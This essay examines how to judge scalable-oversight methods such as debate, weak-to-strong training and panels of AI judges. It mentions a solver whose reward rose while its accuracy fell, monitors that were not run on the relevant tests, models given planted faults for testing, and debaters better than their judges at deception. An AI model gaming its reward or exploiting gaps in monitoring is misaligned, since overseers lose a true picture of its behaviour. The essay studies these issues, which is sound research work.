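Models already do better than experts at some tasks. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that new models abruptly increased the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* says that current systems do novel mathematical research.

People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. An engineer can confirm a vulnerability by triggering it, and software can check a formal proof. It is much harder to confirm that a long program contains no hidden fault, or that a research summary left out nothing important. Scalable oversight is needed first for tasks like these, even if the AI is no better at them than a good specialist.

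The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack already had so much to analyze that it had to leave much of the work to AI agents. The Singapore Consensus warns that people may struggle to verify oversight that developers have handed to AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that scalable oversight is largely theoretical but may not remain so for much longer.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as a sign that keeping AI aligned has become a practical problem. The attack is a poor argument for debate in particular, because OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the tests concerned, so a better way of judging arguments wouldn't have helped.

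### When adoption does harm

Adopting a method can also leave a developer worse off. In Google DeepMind's experiment without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, so a company that watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

Panels of AI judges could give similar false reassurance. Carro and colleagues found that when the judges on a panel were alike, an initially correct minority changed its answer more often than an initially mistaken one. The pattern reversed on diverse panels. A company might use a panel because several opinions sound safer than one, and get worse decisions as a result.

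Both methods could also speed up AI development, which is the main worry in the dispute over human feedback. Weak-to-strong training aims to bring out a model's full ability with poor supervision, which any developer would want for commercial reasons. Irving and colleagues wanted debate to produce agents about as strong as those trained without safety measures, so that safe methods could compete. Adoption of either method therefore wouldn't be enough to show that it made anyone safer.

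### Other tests of value

Researchers could instead state in advance what their method should achieve. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the true side would still have an advantage in debates about claims that are hard to check, and whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuasion and deception. Khan and colleagues' results on persuasion are encouraging, but their judges could rely on verified quotations, so the question about hard-to-check claims remains open.

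A prediction needs a number, such as a ten-point gain in accuracy on questions with no source text. Even then, a researcher can blame a failed prediction on the models being too small. That is sometimes true, as Christiano found with debate, but researchers can make the excuse harder to abuse by naming the model size at which they would give up.

Researchers can also show that a method works by testing it on models with known faults. Kenton and colleagues told their solver to give wrong answers, and found that training overcame the instruction both with and without a critic, though the judge stayed more reliable with a critic. They called this a relatively mild test, since a fault learned in training may be harder to remove than an instruction. Researchers could also pass such a test by planting only faults that their method handles well. The test would be fairer if another team planted the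 faults and included some models with none.

Inventors of methods that nobody needs yet could state the conditions under which a developer would need them. "When AI becomes superhuman" is a bad condition because they can postpone it forever. A better one would be that engineers reviewing AI-written code miss more than a fifth of the serious faults that colleagues have planted in it, which could be measured every year. Inventors could still set the threshold so high that they never have to show that their method works.

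Once the condition holds, adoption becomes a fairer test. Debate may be close to that point, since developers already train models with AI judges on tasks without answer keys. Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies, showing the judge pairs of solutions and making the solver number its steps, and both did worse than no remedy. If debate keeps outperforming simpler remedies outside mathematics, and developers can afford it, its supporters can reasonably ask why nobody uses it. If it does worse than they do, its supporters can no longer explain the lack of adoption by saying that it is too early.
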